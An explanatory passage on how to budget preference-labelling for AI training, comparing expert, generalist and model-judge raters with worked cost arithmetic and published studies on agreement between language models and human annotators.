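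Shorter time limits lower the price of a label but may also lower its accuracy. If the developer in the invented case halved the time for each expert judgment, the price would fall to that of 2.5 generalist labels. The expert would still be worth the price on hard pairs unless accuracy fell from 80 per cent to below about 66 per cent. A pharmacist with no time to open a drug reference, or a specialist who secretly asks a chatbot, could easily fall below that level.

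### Model judges as a cheaper tier

A language model can also compare answers, usually for far less than a generalist would charge and with almost no wait. In the invented case, suppose a model judge is as accurate as a generalist and costs almost nothing. The developer could have it label the easy pairs and spend the entire 10,000-label budget on experts for the 2,000 hard ones. With perfect triage, accuracy would be 84 per cent for the price of the all-generalist plan, falling to 82.8 per cent if triage caught only 60 per cent of the hard pairs.

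Recent evidence suggests that models can match careful people when the instructions are clear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about a given topic. The three researchers and 13 language models applied the same written rules to 100 texts per study, and the researchers compared the results with those of 165 crowd workers. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers considerably less often.

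The models also disagreed with one another mostly on texts that divided the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend running several models and having people review the texts on which the models differ. This triage is cheap and could be tried on preference comparisons, but people would never see the pairs on which all the models make the same mistake. Clarifying vague rules also raised agreement, which suggests that many of the disputed texts needed clearer definitions, not better-qualified readers.

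The study measured agreement without an independent standard of accuracy, so the models and the researchers could have made the same errors. The researchers were PhD students, often applying rules outside their specialities. Sorting texts by a written rule is also different from choosing the better of two free-form answers.

The evidence is weaker and partly out of date for comparisons that need professional knowledge. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers to 25 questions or instructions in their field. Model judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preference 68 per cent of the time and with the psychologists' 64 per cent. The researchers conclude that experts should remain part of the evaluation.

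Those figures don't show that the judges were less accurate than the experts. If each pair had one better answer, a dietitian and a model that were each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would agree 68 per cent of the time. To tell whether the model was the weaker judge, we would need to know how often the dietitians agreed with each other, or check both against an outside standard. In SciArena the gap was real, because researchers agreed with each other much more often than the best of the 2025 models tested agreed with them.

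Model judges can do better than generalists on narrower questions, such as which behaviours an emotional-support reply contains. They do worse when the right choice depends on a policy they haven't been given, as with the contested requests in WildBench.

Asking the same model five times is no substitute for five independent raters, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Using models from several developers should help, but less if the models learned the same misconception from similar text. A developer can check for such errors by having experts judge a random sample of the model-labelled pairs. In the invented case, a 5 per cent sample of the 8,000 easy pairs would take 400 expert judgments and cost as much as 2,000 generalist labels. The three-tier plan would then cost as much as about 12,000 generalist labels, still a third less than using generalists for the easy pairs.
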